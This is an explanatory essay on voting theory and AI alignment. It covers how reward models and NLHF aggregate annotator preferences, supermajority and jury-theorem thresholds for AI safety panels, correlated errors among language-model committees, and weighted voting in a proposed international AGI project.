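If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda rule never ranks the preferred answer lower. Real reward models can rank it lower, because they also have to score answers that no annotator has seen. To do this, they calculate scores from an answer's features, which makes the scores of different answers depend on each other.

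Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can lead a reward model to contradict a unanimous preference. Their theorem covers linear reward models, which add up an answer's features with fixed weights, and a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. For any such loss function, there are answers, features and annotators for which every annotator prefers one answer to another but the best-fitting model gives the other a higher score.

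The construction that Hollender and Kraiczy retell from this proof is easier to follow with named features. Suppose an answer has a length and a warmth. For 60% of annotators, an answer's value is its length plus its warmth. The other 40% only want short answers, so its value to them is minus its length. The annotators compare three answers:

| Answer | Length | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
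|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and warm | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Medium and warm | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Short and neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups rank the answers in opposite orders, so every comparison splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting scores for the three answers are equally spaced. Length alone produces equal spacing, so the fitted score is about 0.27 times length, and warmth gets no weight.

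Another answer could be slightly shorter and warmer than the short one, with length −0.01 and warmth 0.02 on the same scale. Both groups gain 0.01 from it, but the reward model scores it lower because it is shorter. The proof includes near-copies like this one in the training data, and they are so close to the originals that they hardly affect the fit.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial reward models can fail in the same way with very few answers and voters. For quadratic models, eight answers and three voters are enough. They conjecture that the problem extends to deep neural networks, including transformers, when the features are fixed in advance.

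Their positive result for linear models depends on comparisons that are evenly spread and equal in size. A developer can rescale comparisons to the same size, but may have to collect more data to spread them evenly. With both conditions met, the fitted model can still contradict the majority on some pairs, even when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a defect. If two camps want different things, strict majority rule switches completely from one camp's preference to the other's when support crosses 50%, and a compromise may be better.

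Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An answer that is better on every principle could then score lower.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) calculate what a linear reward model would need in order to respect both unanimous and majority preferences. Linear models can't represent every ranking. If three answers differ only in length, for example, a linear model can rank them from shortest to longest or the reverse, but it can't put the medium one first.

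Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate correction to each answer's score. They find the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and the majority preferences left after breaking any cycles. These corrections exist only for answers in the data, so a developer can't apply them to new answers. A second version also penalises the linear part of the score for each pair it ranks wrongly, and the developer then uses only that part.

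They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. In that data, groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. In samples of 500 such votes, standard Bradley–Terry fitting reversed 17.51% of the unanimous and majority preferences, while the new method reversed 1.39%. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 2.24% and 0.44%, so the failure that Ge and colleagues proved possible occurs on real rankings.

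The improvement is less certain than it looks, because it was measured on the same preferences the method was fitting. The 500 votes contain at most 3,000 pairs and the model has 768 adjustable weights, so a close fit to those pairs is weak evidence of how it would rank new answers.

### Reward models that can tell more answers apart

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that giving a reward model more detail about answers has a drawback as well as a benefit. In their example, two thirds of annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer answer 2 to answer 3, and two thirds prefer answer 3 to answer 1.

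A reward model that can't distinguish answer 1 from answer 3 must give them the same score, so it predicts an even split between them, although annotators prefer answer 3 by two to one. A model that can distinguish all three answers still can't match the annotators' preferences, because those preferences form a cycle. Predicting a share of two thirds at each step of the cycle requires a score gap of ln 2, about 0.69. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the answer where it started.

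Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error is the sum of the information lost by treating different answers as the same and the error introduced by forcing the remaining preferences onto a single scale. Under mild assumptions, distinguishing answers in more detail reduces the first and raises a lower bound on the second. In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

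The cycle gives developers no reason to blur the differences between answers. In the three-answer example, both reward models do best by predicting an even split on every pair, so their total error is the same. More generally, a reward model can ignore extra detail, so extra detail can increase total error only if something else limits the model or its training. The coarse model also makes the disagreement harder to notice.

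### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Some voting rules, such as the maximal lottery from the previous section, don't put answers on a single scale. The maximal lottery is also the safest strategy in a game where two players each choose an answer, possibly at random. A player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's answer minus the share who prefer the opponent's. If a player uses the maximal lottery, their average payoff is at least zero, whatever the opponent does.

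When Ana, Boris and Chen vote on the medical chatbot, Advise, Inform and Refer each beat one rival and lose to the other by the same margin, so the maximal lottery gives each policy a probability of one third. In the example with the 51% and 49% groups, A beats both rivals, so the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 100%, whereas the Borda rule picks B.

Randomness therefore does not protect the 49% who rank A last. B's probability would also jump from 0% to 100% if 2% of annotators moved from the larger group to the smaller one.

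A chatbot can give far too many answers for anyone to list them all. Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, therefore plays the same game between whole chatbots. It looks for

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers chatbot π's answer to chatbot π′'s, averaged over prompts. In other words, π* does as well as possible against its toughest opponent. In practice, developers approach this solution by training a model against versions of itself, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery.

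NLHF deals with cycles without breaking them, but it only partly solves the problem of duplicates. Exact copies do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can affect it, no matter how similar they are.

### Strength of preference and distortion

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Gölz and colleagues model the strength of preferences by giving each annotator a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. An annotator picks y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 4.6, an annotator choosing between answers with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

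Suppose one answer is vital to about 19% of annotators, who get a utility of 1 from it and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 81% get 0 from the vital answer and 0.1 from each of the others. At β = 4.6, the first group picks the vital answer 99% of the time and the second group picks it 39% of the time, so the vital answer wins half of its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly against each other. The vital answer has an average utility of 0.19, more than twice the 0.08 of any other answer, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the others.

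Distortion measures how much a rule can lose in this way. For a rule f, it is the worst case, over all possible populations, of

(highest achievable average utility) / (average utility of what f chooses).

A distortion of 1 means that the rule always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 2 means that it may achieve only half as much. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each annotator makes one comparison and there are many answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

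(β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

This is about β/2 when β is large. At β = 4.6 it is 2.34, so even the best rule guarantees only about 43% of the achievable average utility.

| Setting, for large β | RLHF | NLHF | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | Between about β and a multiple of β² | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| With a penalty | Can grow exponentially with β | About β/2 | About β/2 |
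| With a penalty, and the two answers in a pair not drawn independently | No upper limit | About β/2 | About β/2 |

NLHF meets the bound exactly. On average, its solution wins at least half of its comparisons against any chatbot that the penalty allows. That includes the chatbot with the highest average utility, so the solution's average utility cannot be much lower.

At β = 4.6 and without a penalty, Gölz and colleagues' upper bound for RLHF is 5.5. The exponential result comes from a case in which annotators mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, and rarely with each other. The penalty then makes c almost unavailable, so the chatbot has to choose between a and b. A tiny minority strongly prefers b to c, which lifts b's score above a's, although a has a far higher average utility.

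This case depends on a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers that the original model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. Distortion is a worst-case measure, so these bounds do not show how much utility any existing chatbot loses.

The same issue affects Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the top-ranked model may not have the highest average utility. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns Gölz and colleagues because the ranking can depend on which pairs users see.

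More informative questions could reduce the problem. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. The time an annotator takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. This information would also help with goals other than high average utility. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

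### The objection to deciding by lottery

NLHF has the better guarantee, but when preferences are cyclic it answers at random, which people may reasonably object to. If the medical chatbot follows Advise, Inform and Refer a third of the time each, two patients with the same symptoms can get different responses, and nobody can give them a reason for the difference.

Users can also ask again, and someone who wants tailored medical advice has an 87% chance of getting it at least once in five independent attempts. People who voted for Refer because they consider such advice dangerous would therefore get much less protection than a one-third share suggests.

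The developer could draw one policy at random and keep it for a year. This would stop users from repeating the draw, but one group would get everything it wanted and the others would get nothing. The developer could also show several answers side by side, which suits questions of opinion but can't settle whether the chatbot should give a diagnosis at all.

Supporters of lotteries can reply that any rule without randomness also has to break the cycle somewhere, and that someone has to decide where. A lottery at least takes its probabilities from the votes. This argument is good for questions on which varied answers do little harm, such as requests for story ideas, but much weaker for safety rules, because a single dangerous answer may cause harm.

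### Hired annotators as voters

In all of these results, the annotators are the electorate, and P(y ≻ z) is the share of them who prefer y to z. But developers hire their annotators, who therefore lack the mandate of either an elected representative or a citizens' panel drawn by lot. Voters can remove a representative, and a panel can claim to stand for the public because everyone had a chance of being picked.

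Annotators may not be giving their own opinions. Hollender and Kraiczy describe how Anthropic asked annotators to judge how helpful, honest and harmless answers were. Annotators who apply a company's guidelines are following instructions more than voting, and the people who wrote the guidelines may already have made the most important decisions.

A better voting rule can't correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators. Suppose 51% of the public prefers A to B, but only 45% of the annotators do. A maximal lottery would then choose B, although it would choose A if the whole public voted. Choosing annotators at random from the public would remove this bias, but not the random error. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points, too large to settle a 51–49 split. Random selection would also leave open which population should be consulted.

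Even a perfectly representative group of annotators would not control the outcome, because the developer decides which answers the annotators compare. Suppose a share p of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the rest rank them B, C, A. A's Borda score is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so A wins only if p is more than two thirds. Without C, A would need only a simple majority.

The developer can raise the requirement further by adding more answers like C, which everyone ranks below B and which B's supporters rank above A. With k such answers, A needs the support of more than (k + 1)/(k + 2) of the annotators, which is 75% for two answers and 90% for eight. The annotators see only two answers at a time, so they cannot tell that A needs a supermajority to win.

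## How large a majority to require

A developer can create a hidden supermajority requirement by choosing which answers to compare, but an organisation that sets a voting threshold openly has to justify it. Some justifications are based on what voters want and others on how likely voters are to be right. The thresholds they support range from a bare majority to unanimity.

### Two theorems in favour of a simple majority

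The mathematician Kenneth May proved the best-known argument for a simple majority in 1952. It covers a vote between two options, such as adopting a clause or rejecting it. The premises, as Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, set them out, are:

1. The rule returns a result (yes, no or a tie) for every possible combination of votes.
2. Swapping two voters' ballots changes nothing (anonymity).
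3. If every voter switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
4. If some voters switch from no to yes and nobody switches back, the result never moves towards no (monotonicity).
5. In a tie, a single switch from no to yes makes the proposal pass (positive responsiveness).

Only simple majority rule satisfies all five conditions. Suppose there are 1,000 voters. Anonymity means that only the number of yes votes matters. A 500–500 split must be a tie, because it stays 500–500 if everyone switches sides. One more yes vote must then pass the proposal, and monotonicity means that any larger number must pass it too. Neutrality means that the proposal fails with fewer than 500 yes votes.

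A supermajority rule violates neutrality, the principle that a voting rule should treat the alternatives equally. When the medical-policy clause fails under a two-thirds threshold despite 63% support, the other 37% prevail with far fewer votes than its supporters would need.

Goodin and List describe a neutral supermajority rule, under which the status quo also needs two thirds of the vote to survive. If the vote splits 63 to 37, neither option wins, and some other body, such as a court or a lower level of government, has to decide. They prove that no rule can at once give a minority a veto, treat both options alike, and avoid ties whenever one side has more votes.

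The argument for majority rule from May's theorem is therefore only as strong as the case for treating the options alike. Criminal courts deliberately favor acquittal, because most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A similar presumption against releasing a dangerous AI system may be reasonable, but it needs its own justification and an identifiable status quo. A national vote on AI therapy chatbots would have no single existing policy to protect, because only some US states ban them.

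The second theorem appeals to self-interest. The political scientist Douglas Rae asked which threshold people would choose if they did not yet know what they would be voting on. Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that they would choose a simple majority. The argument assumes that everyone is equally likely to end up on either side of a vote. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2017) emphasises that it also assumes a person gains as much from a proposal they like as they lose from one they dislike. The best rule is then the one that gives each person the highest chance of agreeing with the result.

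Suppose three people each favour a proposal with probability one half, independently. Each agrees with the result 75% of the time under simple majority, but only 62.5% of the time if passing a proposal requires unanimity. Simple majority does better because it satisfies the larger side in every vote. Supermajorities can do much worse when most proposals are popular. Nakada and colleagues consider a large group with a two-thirds threshold, in which each person favours a typical proposal with a probability between one half and two thirds. If that probability is 60%, almost every proposal fails, and each person gets the result they want only 40% of the time.

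Rae's argument for a simple majority rests on a weak premise, that each opponent loses as much as each supporter gains. If each opponent loses L times as much as each supporter gains, a proposal raises total welfare only when its share of the vote is above L/(L + 1). That is one half for L = 1, two thirds for L = 2 and 90% for L = 9. The same reasoning could therefore justify a high threshold for a change that makes a chatbot slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms a few. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, add that when people's preferences are correlated, another rule can sometimes leave everyone better off on average than majority rule does.

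### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed choosing the threshold that minimizes the sum of two losses: the expected harm from decisions that others impose on you, and the time and effort spent reaching agreement. A higher threshold reduces the first but increases the second.

For example, let q be the threshold as a share of the votes. Suppose the expected harm from being outvoted is 100(1 − q)² and the burden of reaching agreement, in the same units, is 50q². The total is lowest at q = 2/3, where it is about 33, compared with 37.5 at one half and 50 at unanimity. If the burden of reaching agreement doubles, the best threshold falls to one half. An urgent decision, such as whether to suspend a model that is leaking users' data, would therefore need a lower threshold than a revision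 of the model's principles, which can wait.

The model does not single out one half as the best threshold, though many readers take it as a defence of majority rule. Nguyen (2024) points out in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* that the best threshold depends on the shape of the cost curves, and that some shapes produce several optimal thresholds. With costs of 100√(1 − q) and 100√q, for instance, the total is 100 at both extremes and 141 in the middle. Letting any one person decide and requiring everyone to agree would then be equally good under the model, and both would be optimal. Nobody has measured these curves for decisions about AI, so for now the model is more useful for comparing decisions than for calculating a percentage.

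Simulations give some idea of what a parliament loses by requiring a larger majority. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo, 2026) models a parliament of 1,000 members with two disciplined parties and a varying number of independents chosen by lot. It tests thresholds of 1/2, 4/7, 3/5 and 2/3, and scores each parliament by the share of proposals it passed multiplied by their average benefit to society.

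Higher thresholds meant that fewer proposals passed. When the parties were almost equal in size, only a simple majority kept the parliament working well. When one party dominated, a higher threshold could improve the results, because it forced that party to find allies. A party with 70% of the party seats can pass laws alone under simple majority if there are no more than 284 independents, but under a two-thirds rule only if there are no more than 46. A supermajority may therefore do more good in a body with one dominant bloc, such as a standards committee on which most members work for AI companies, than in an evenly divided one.

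### Thresholds that prevent cycles

A high enough threshold can also prevent Condorcet cycles like the one between Advise, Inform and Refer. Greenberg (1979) showed in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* that, with n voters and T options, there is always at least one option that no other can replace if and only if replacing an option takes more than n(T − 1)/T votes.

For three options, that means more than two thirds. Each majority in the medical chatbot cycle is exactly two thirds, so none would be enough, and the policy already in force would stay, good or bad. For ten options, the requirement is more than 90%, because majorities of exactly 90% can still form a cycle. This happens when ten voters rank ten options in the same circular order, each starting at a different option. Nine voters prefer A to B, nine prefer B to C, and so on around the circle.

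Greenberg's other bound applies when a policy consists of m separate issues, each of which can vary continuously. If people have continuous preferences and like compromises, replacing a policy must take more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. This threshold is one half for one issue, which matches the result for the median in the vote on error rates. It rises to two thirds for two issues and 98% for an AI constitution with 50 independent issues.

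In *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, Crès and Ünver (2005) explain the worst case behind this bound. Suppose there are two issues, such as how cautious a chatbot is and how much detail it gives, and voters form three equal camps whose preferred policies are the corners of a triangle. Moving any policy inside the triangle straight towards one side brings it closer to the two camps at the ends of that side, so two thirds of the voters always want a change.

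Much lower thresholds are enough if voters do not form separate camps. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) proves that a 64% threshold eliminates all cycles, however many issues there are, if voters' attitudes are similar enough. Roughly, this means that each voter prefers policies closer to their ideal, and that the ideals spread out from a common centre without separate clusters. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows under weaker conditions that no 64% majority can replace the average of voters' ideal policies.

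The triangle also shows where this number comes from. If voters are spread evenly across it instead of concentrated at its corners, any straight line through its centre of gravity has at most 5/9 of them, or about 56%, on either side. A rival policy can therefore win at most that share of the vote against the average policy. With more issues, the limit rises towards 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, and never reaches 64%.

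It is unclear which case is closer to public opinion on AI. An AI constitution may cover dozens of topics, but people's views on them could vary along only a few dimensions. Crès and Ünver cite research on the US Congress in which two dimensions almost always explained more than 80% of the variation in votes. If two dimensions also explained most of the variation in views on AI, Greenberg's bound would be about two thirds even for a long document. A population split between those who want strict safety rules, those who want few restrictions and those who mainly want job protection would look more like the triangle with three camps.

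Simple majorities may also be more stable than these bounds suggest. Crès and Tvede (2025) prove in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* that there is always some policy that no simple majority would vote to change, if each voter supports a change only when it lies within 45 degrees of the voter's preferred direction. Voters who are unsure, or who see no clear improvement, count as supporting the current policy.

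### Votes as evidence about safety

The arguments above don't consider that a vote can be mistaken. A panel voting on whether a chatbot is safe enough to release is partly judging a fact, and it can get that fact wrong. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, concerns such votes. If each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right 90% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is almost never wrong.

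A simple majority treats approving an unsafe system and refusing a safe one as equally bad. To weigh them differently, suppose a panel has n members, each of whom judges safe and unsafe systems correctly with probability p. Let k be the harm from approving an unsafe system divided by the harm from refusing a safe one, multiplied by the odds, before anyone votes, that a system is unsafe. If a wrongful approval does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and the panel sees five safe systems for every unsafe one, then k = 100 × 1/5 = 20.

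If a members approve, the probability of that particular set of votes is pᵃ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵃ for a safe system and (1 − p)ᵃpⁿ⁻ᵃ for an unsafe one. Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the evidence for safety:

(p/(1 − p))²ᵃ⁻ⁿ

Approval has the lower expected cost when this number is at least k. Taking logarithms and solving for a gives the number of approvals needed:

a ≥ n/2 + ln k / (2 ln(p/(1 − p))), rounded up.

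For n = 9, p = 0.7 and k = 20, the formula gives 4.5 + 1.77 = 6.27, so the panel should require seven approvals. Li and Hai (2026) prove a more general version in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*.

| k | Approvals needed out of 9 if p = 0.6 | If p = 0.7 | If p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 100 | Not even 9 are enough | 8 | 6 |
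| 1,000 | Not even 9 are enough | 9 | 7 |

With a seven-vote threshold, the panel approves only 0.4% of unsafe systems but refuses 54% of safe ones. With a five-vote threshold, it would make each mistake about 10% of the time. At k = 20, the five-vote threshold is worse than refusing every system without a vote, since its expected loss is 0.1 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.1, on a scale where refusing everything has a loss of 1.

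A panel of 101 members with the same accuracy needs only 53 approvals, barely a majority, because the strength of the evidence depends on the lead (approvals minus refusals), not the percentage. Each approval multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3 and each refusal divides them by 7/3, so opposite votes cancel out. A lead of three gives evidence of about 13 to 1, which is too weak for k = 20, while a lead of five gives about 69 to 1. Votes of 7–2 and 53–48 both have a lead of five, so they are equally strong evidence.

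The larger panel is also far more reliable, because a safe system will usually win about 71 of the 101 votes. Both error rates are below one in 10,000. Even 1,000 voters who are right only 51% of the time would need 538 approvals. But if voters are right less than half the time, their approval is evidence against safety. This could happen on technical questions where most people share a misconception.

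**Differences in accuracy.** Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, show that independent voters should have weights proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a voter is right. A member who is right 90% of the time would count as much as about 2.6 members who are right 70% of the time. Someone would first have to measure each member's accuracy, which is difficult for rare dangers.

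**Strategic votes.** The calculation assumes that members vote as they see the evidence, but under unanimity they may have a reason not to. A member's vote matters only if the other eight approve, and eight approvals are evidence of about 879 to 1. A member with doubts could reasonably conclude that the others are right and approve too. If everyone reasons this way, the votes carry no information. At seven of nine, members don't have this reason. A member's vote then matters only if the others split 6–2. Approving brings the evidence to 69 to 1, above the required 20 to 1, and refusing brings it to 13 to 1, below the requirement. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) describes a large literature that finds unanimity worse than majority rule at pooling information, but notes that this literature leaves out how the rule affects what people propose. For example, a developer who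 needs seven votes may submit a safer system than one who needs five.

**Stopping a system.** The threshold of seven protects people from unsafe systems, whichever policy is the status quo. If new evidence leads the panel to vote again on a chatbot that is already running, and the costs are unchanged, the chatbot should still need seven approvals, so three objections should be enough to stop it. A rule that required seven votes for any change would keep the chatbot running even if six members considered it unsafe. Stopping a system that people rely on may have its own costs, which would lower k, but that is different from favouring a system because it already exists.

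### When voters make the same mistakes

The result for 101 voters depends heavily on members' errors being independent. Suppose that one unsafe system in ten has a hidden fault, and that members vote on it as they would on a safe system. Each member's accuracy on unsafe systems falls only from 70% to 66%, but a panel that requires 53 approvals now approves about 10% of unsafe systems instead of fewer than one in 10,000.

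Raising the threshold does not solve this. Any pattern of votes is at most ten times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, because a tenth of unsafe systems produce the same votes as safe ones. With k = 20, even 101 approvals out of 101 are not enough. The panel must either refuse every system or find evidence other than its members' votes, such as a test designed to reveal the fault.

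A July 2026 study by Li and Hai measured shared errors among AI models. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers: factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. About half of the mathematical solutions and 44% of the programs contained a planted error. Each model judged every item four times, once without randomness and three times with it, producing 174,384 votes.

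The errors overlapped a great deal. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, pairs of open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. Repeated votes by the same model had a median of 1.00, so asking one model three times and taking the majority hardly helped.

For a very large committee whose members are all equally accurate and equally correlated, Li and Hai calculate the error that remains under majority voting as

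Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A single agent with 80% accuracy is wrong 20% of the time. Over the middle 90% of the correlations they measured between families, from 0.24 to 0.85, majority voting leaves between 21% and 90% of that error. The committee would still be wrong between about 4% and 18% of the time, no matter how many agents joined it. With independent errors, the figure would fall to zero.

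Li and Hai then tested whether better thresholds help. They estimated each model's accuracy and the correlations on half of the items, and used the other half to test committees of three to nine agents with values of k from 0.25 to 4. Average loss (lower is better) was 60.25 under simple majority, 52.50 with thresholds that accounted for the severity of each kind of mistake but assumed independence, and 50.77 with thresholds that also allowed for correlation. Most of the improvement therefore came from accounting for severity.

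Allowing for correlation might matter more when k is much larger than 4, because a rare shared mistake can then account for most of the total loss, as in the example with the hidden fault. The test items also had known answers, whereas it may take years to learn whether a released system was safe. Members of a human committee may share fewer errors than language models do, but their errors will not be independent if they all read the same safety report from the developer.

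Shared errors can even make unanimity a bad sign. If voters err together more often on unsafe systems than on safe ones, near-unanimous approval may be more typical of a shared mistake than of a safe system. Li and Hai show that the best rule can then be to approve a system only when support is high but not overwhelming. A real panel would struggle to justify rejecting a system because every member had voted for it, but it could treat unexpected unanimity as a reason for further testing.

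### The Axiom of Consent

A threshold can identify safe systems well and still let some people impose risks on others. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) starts from this problem. Its axiom is that "No entity should be bound by a commitment it did not authorize," with each party's standing weighted by its stake in the outcome.

Formally, let sᵢ be party i's stake, and let cᵢ be 1 if that party consents and 0 otherwise. A decision has authorisation at threshold θ if

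(s₁c₁ + … + sₙcₙ)/(s₁ + … + sₙ) ≥ θ.

The axiom corresponds to θ = 1, where anyone with a stake above zero can block the decision, whatever its size. Farzulla calls every lower value a relaxation, because it lets decisions bind some affected people without their authorisation.

When the threshold is below unanimity, the outcome can depend on how the stakes are estimated. Suppose patients, doctors and a company have stakes of 5, 3 and 2 in a medical chatbot, and only the doctors object. The consenting share is 70%, which meets a two-thirds threshold. If the stakes are estimated at 4, 4 and 2, the share is 60% and the proposal fails. Farzulla recommends reporting the result for every plausible estimate, and treating it as unresolved if the proposal passes under some estimates and fails under others. People who don't respond should not be counted as consenting.

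Requiring unanimity can cause deadlock, because one person could hold out for a better deal, veto a proposal for strategic reasons or delay an urgent decision. Flater (2024) writes in *Measuring social consensus* that under unanimity a defender of the status quo has the power of a dictator. Unanimity is also impossible for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

Farzulla accepts that institutions may need lower thresholds, but says they should not then describe the result as everyone's consent. In an emergency, for example, they should record why they lowered the threshold, when the exception expires, and how people can ratify the decision or obtain a remedy afterwards. This is a good reply to the objection that the axiom would paralyse every institution, since institutions can still act if they acknowledge that not everyone consented. But it also means that the axiom does not help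 them choose between a threshold of 51% and one of 90%.

Refusing a proposal can also bind people. Suppose a company's chatbot already gives tailored medical advice, and one person vetoes a proposal to stop it. The patients who wanted it to stop are then bound by a policy they never authorised. Rae made the same point about unanimity in general, noting that if every outcome needed unanimous support, a group could refuse both to change a policy and to keep it. Farzulla recognises that a default is a decision and that whoever designed it needs authorisation. If people disagree about both the change and the default, both violate the axiom, but the group still has to choose one.

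### Facts and value judgments behind a threshold

For a vote among 1,000 people, the arguments lead to very different numbers:

| Argument | Votes needed | Facts it depends on | Value judgments it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 501 | Whether there are only two options | Whether to treat change and the status quo alike |
| Rae and Taylor | 501 | How likely each person is to be on either side, and how much they gain or lose | Whether to judge a rule by its average results |
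| Unequal losses, with L = 2 | 667 | How much opponents lose and supporters gain | Whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss |
| Buchanan and Tullock | The number with the lowest total cost | How long agreement takes and what delay costs | How to compare delay with harm to people who are outvoted |
| Caplin and Nalebuff | 640 | Whether views spread out from a common centre | How much stability is worth |
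| Greenberg, with three options | 667 | How many options or separate issues there are | How much stability is worth |
| Votes as evidence, with p = 0.7 and k = 20 | 502 | How accurate voters are, whether they err together and how many systems are unsafe | How much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal |
| Axiom of Consent | 1,000 | Whom the decision affects | Whether it is ever acceptable to bind people without their consent |

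The evidence argument applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it is most relevant when a panel of experts assesses a danger. A vote on whether to release a medical chatbot usually combines a question of fact with one of values, since people may agree about its error rate but disagree about whether that rate is acceptable.

People can agree on a threshold without agreeing on every value judgment. For nine independent panel members who are each right 70% of the time, requiring seven approvals is best for any k between about 13 and 69. Here k is how many times as bad a wrongful approval is as a wrongful refusal, divided by the number of safe systems for every unsafe one. If two people agree that there are five safe systems for every unsafe one, they could both accept this requirement even if one thinks a wrongful approval is 70 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (k = 14) and the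 other thinks it is 300 times as bad (k = 60).

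## Weighted votes and vetoes in proposals for an international AI project

States that differ greatly in wealth and technology may refuse to join an organisation that gives them equal votes, so some organisations use weighted voting. Member i has a weight wᵢ, and a proposal passes if its supporters' weights add up to at least a quota q. Farzulla's consent formula works the same way, with stakes as the weights. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, about 20% of international organisations used weighted voting in the decades after the Second World War, around 45% used majority voting with equal votes, and 35% required unanimity.

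### Counting decisive votes

A member can have many votes but no power. Suppose A and B have 35 votes each, C has 30, and a proposal needs 67 of the 100. A and B together have 70, enough to pass it with or without C. Either of them with C has only 65, so C's vote never changes the result.

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power. Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s. A member is decisive in a combination of yes votes if the proposal passes but would fail if that member alone switched to no. If sᵢ is the number of combinations in which member i is decisive, that member's index is sᵢ/(s₁ + … + sₙ).

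| Voting yes | Votes | Decisive members if q = 67 | Decisive members if q = 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | A and B | A and B |
| A and C | 65 | Proposal fails | A and C |
| B and C | 65 | Proposal fails | B and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A and B | None |

With a quota of 67, A and B each have an index of 50% and C has zero. If the quota drops to 51 and the votes stay the same, all three have an index of one third.

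The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it measures the power that the rules give a member and ignores alliances. If A and B always disagreed, C would decide every vote at a quota of 51.

### A project modelled on Intelsat

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a coalition of mostly democratic states build artificial general intelligence (AGI). MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that the US and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network.

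The project would have nine founders: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

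Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need a simple majority. The US can therefore make these decisions alone, even if the others cast all of their 48% against it. Its Banzhaf index for them is 100%, and everyone else's is zero.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company develops the AI, what limits apply to the AI's constitution, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The US can block any of these decisions because no group can reach two thirds of the votes without it. Any four founders can also block them, however little equity they hold, because six of the nine founders must agree.

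### Which equity carries votes

The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the founder requirement and calls only for two thirds of the vote share. It also denies votes to companies and lists influence over decisions as a benefit for member countries only, so it is unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries any votes.

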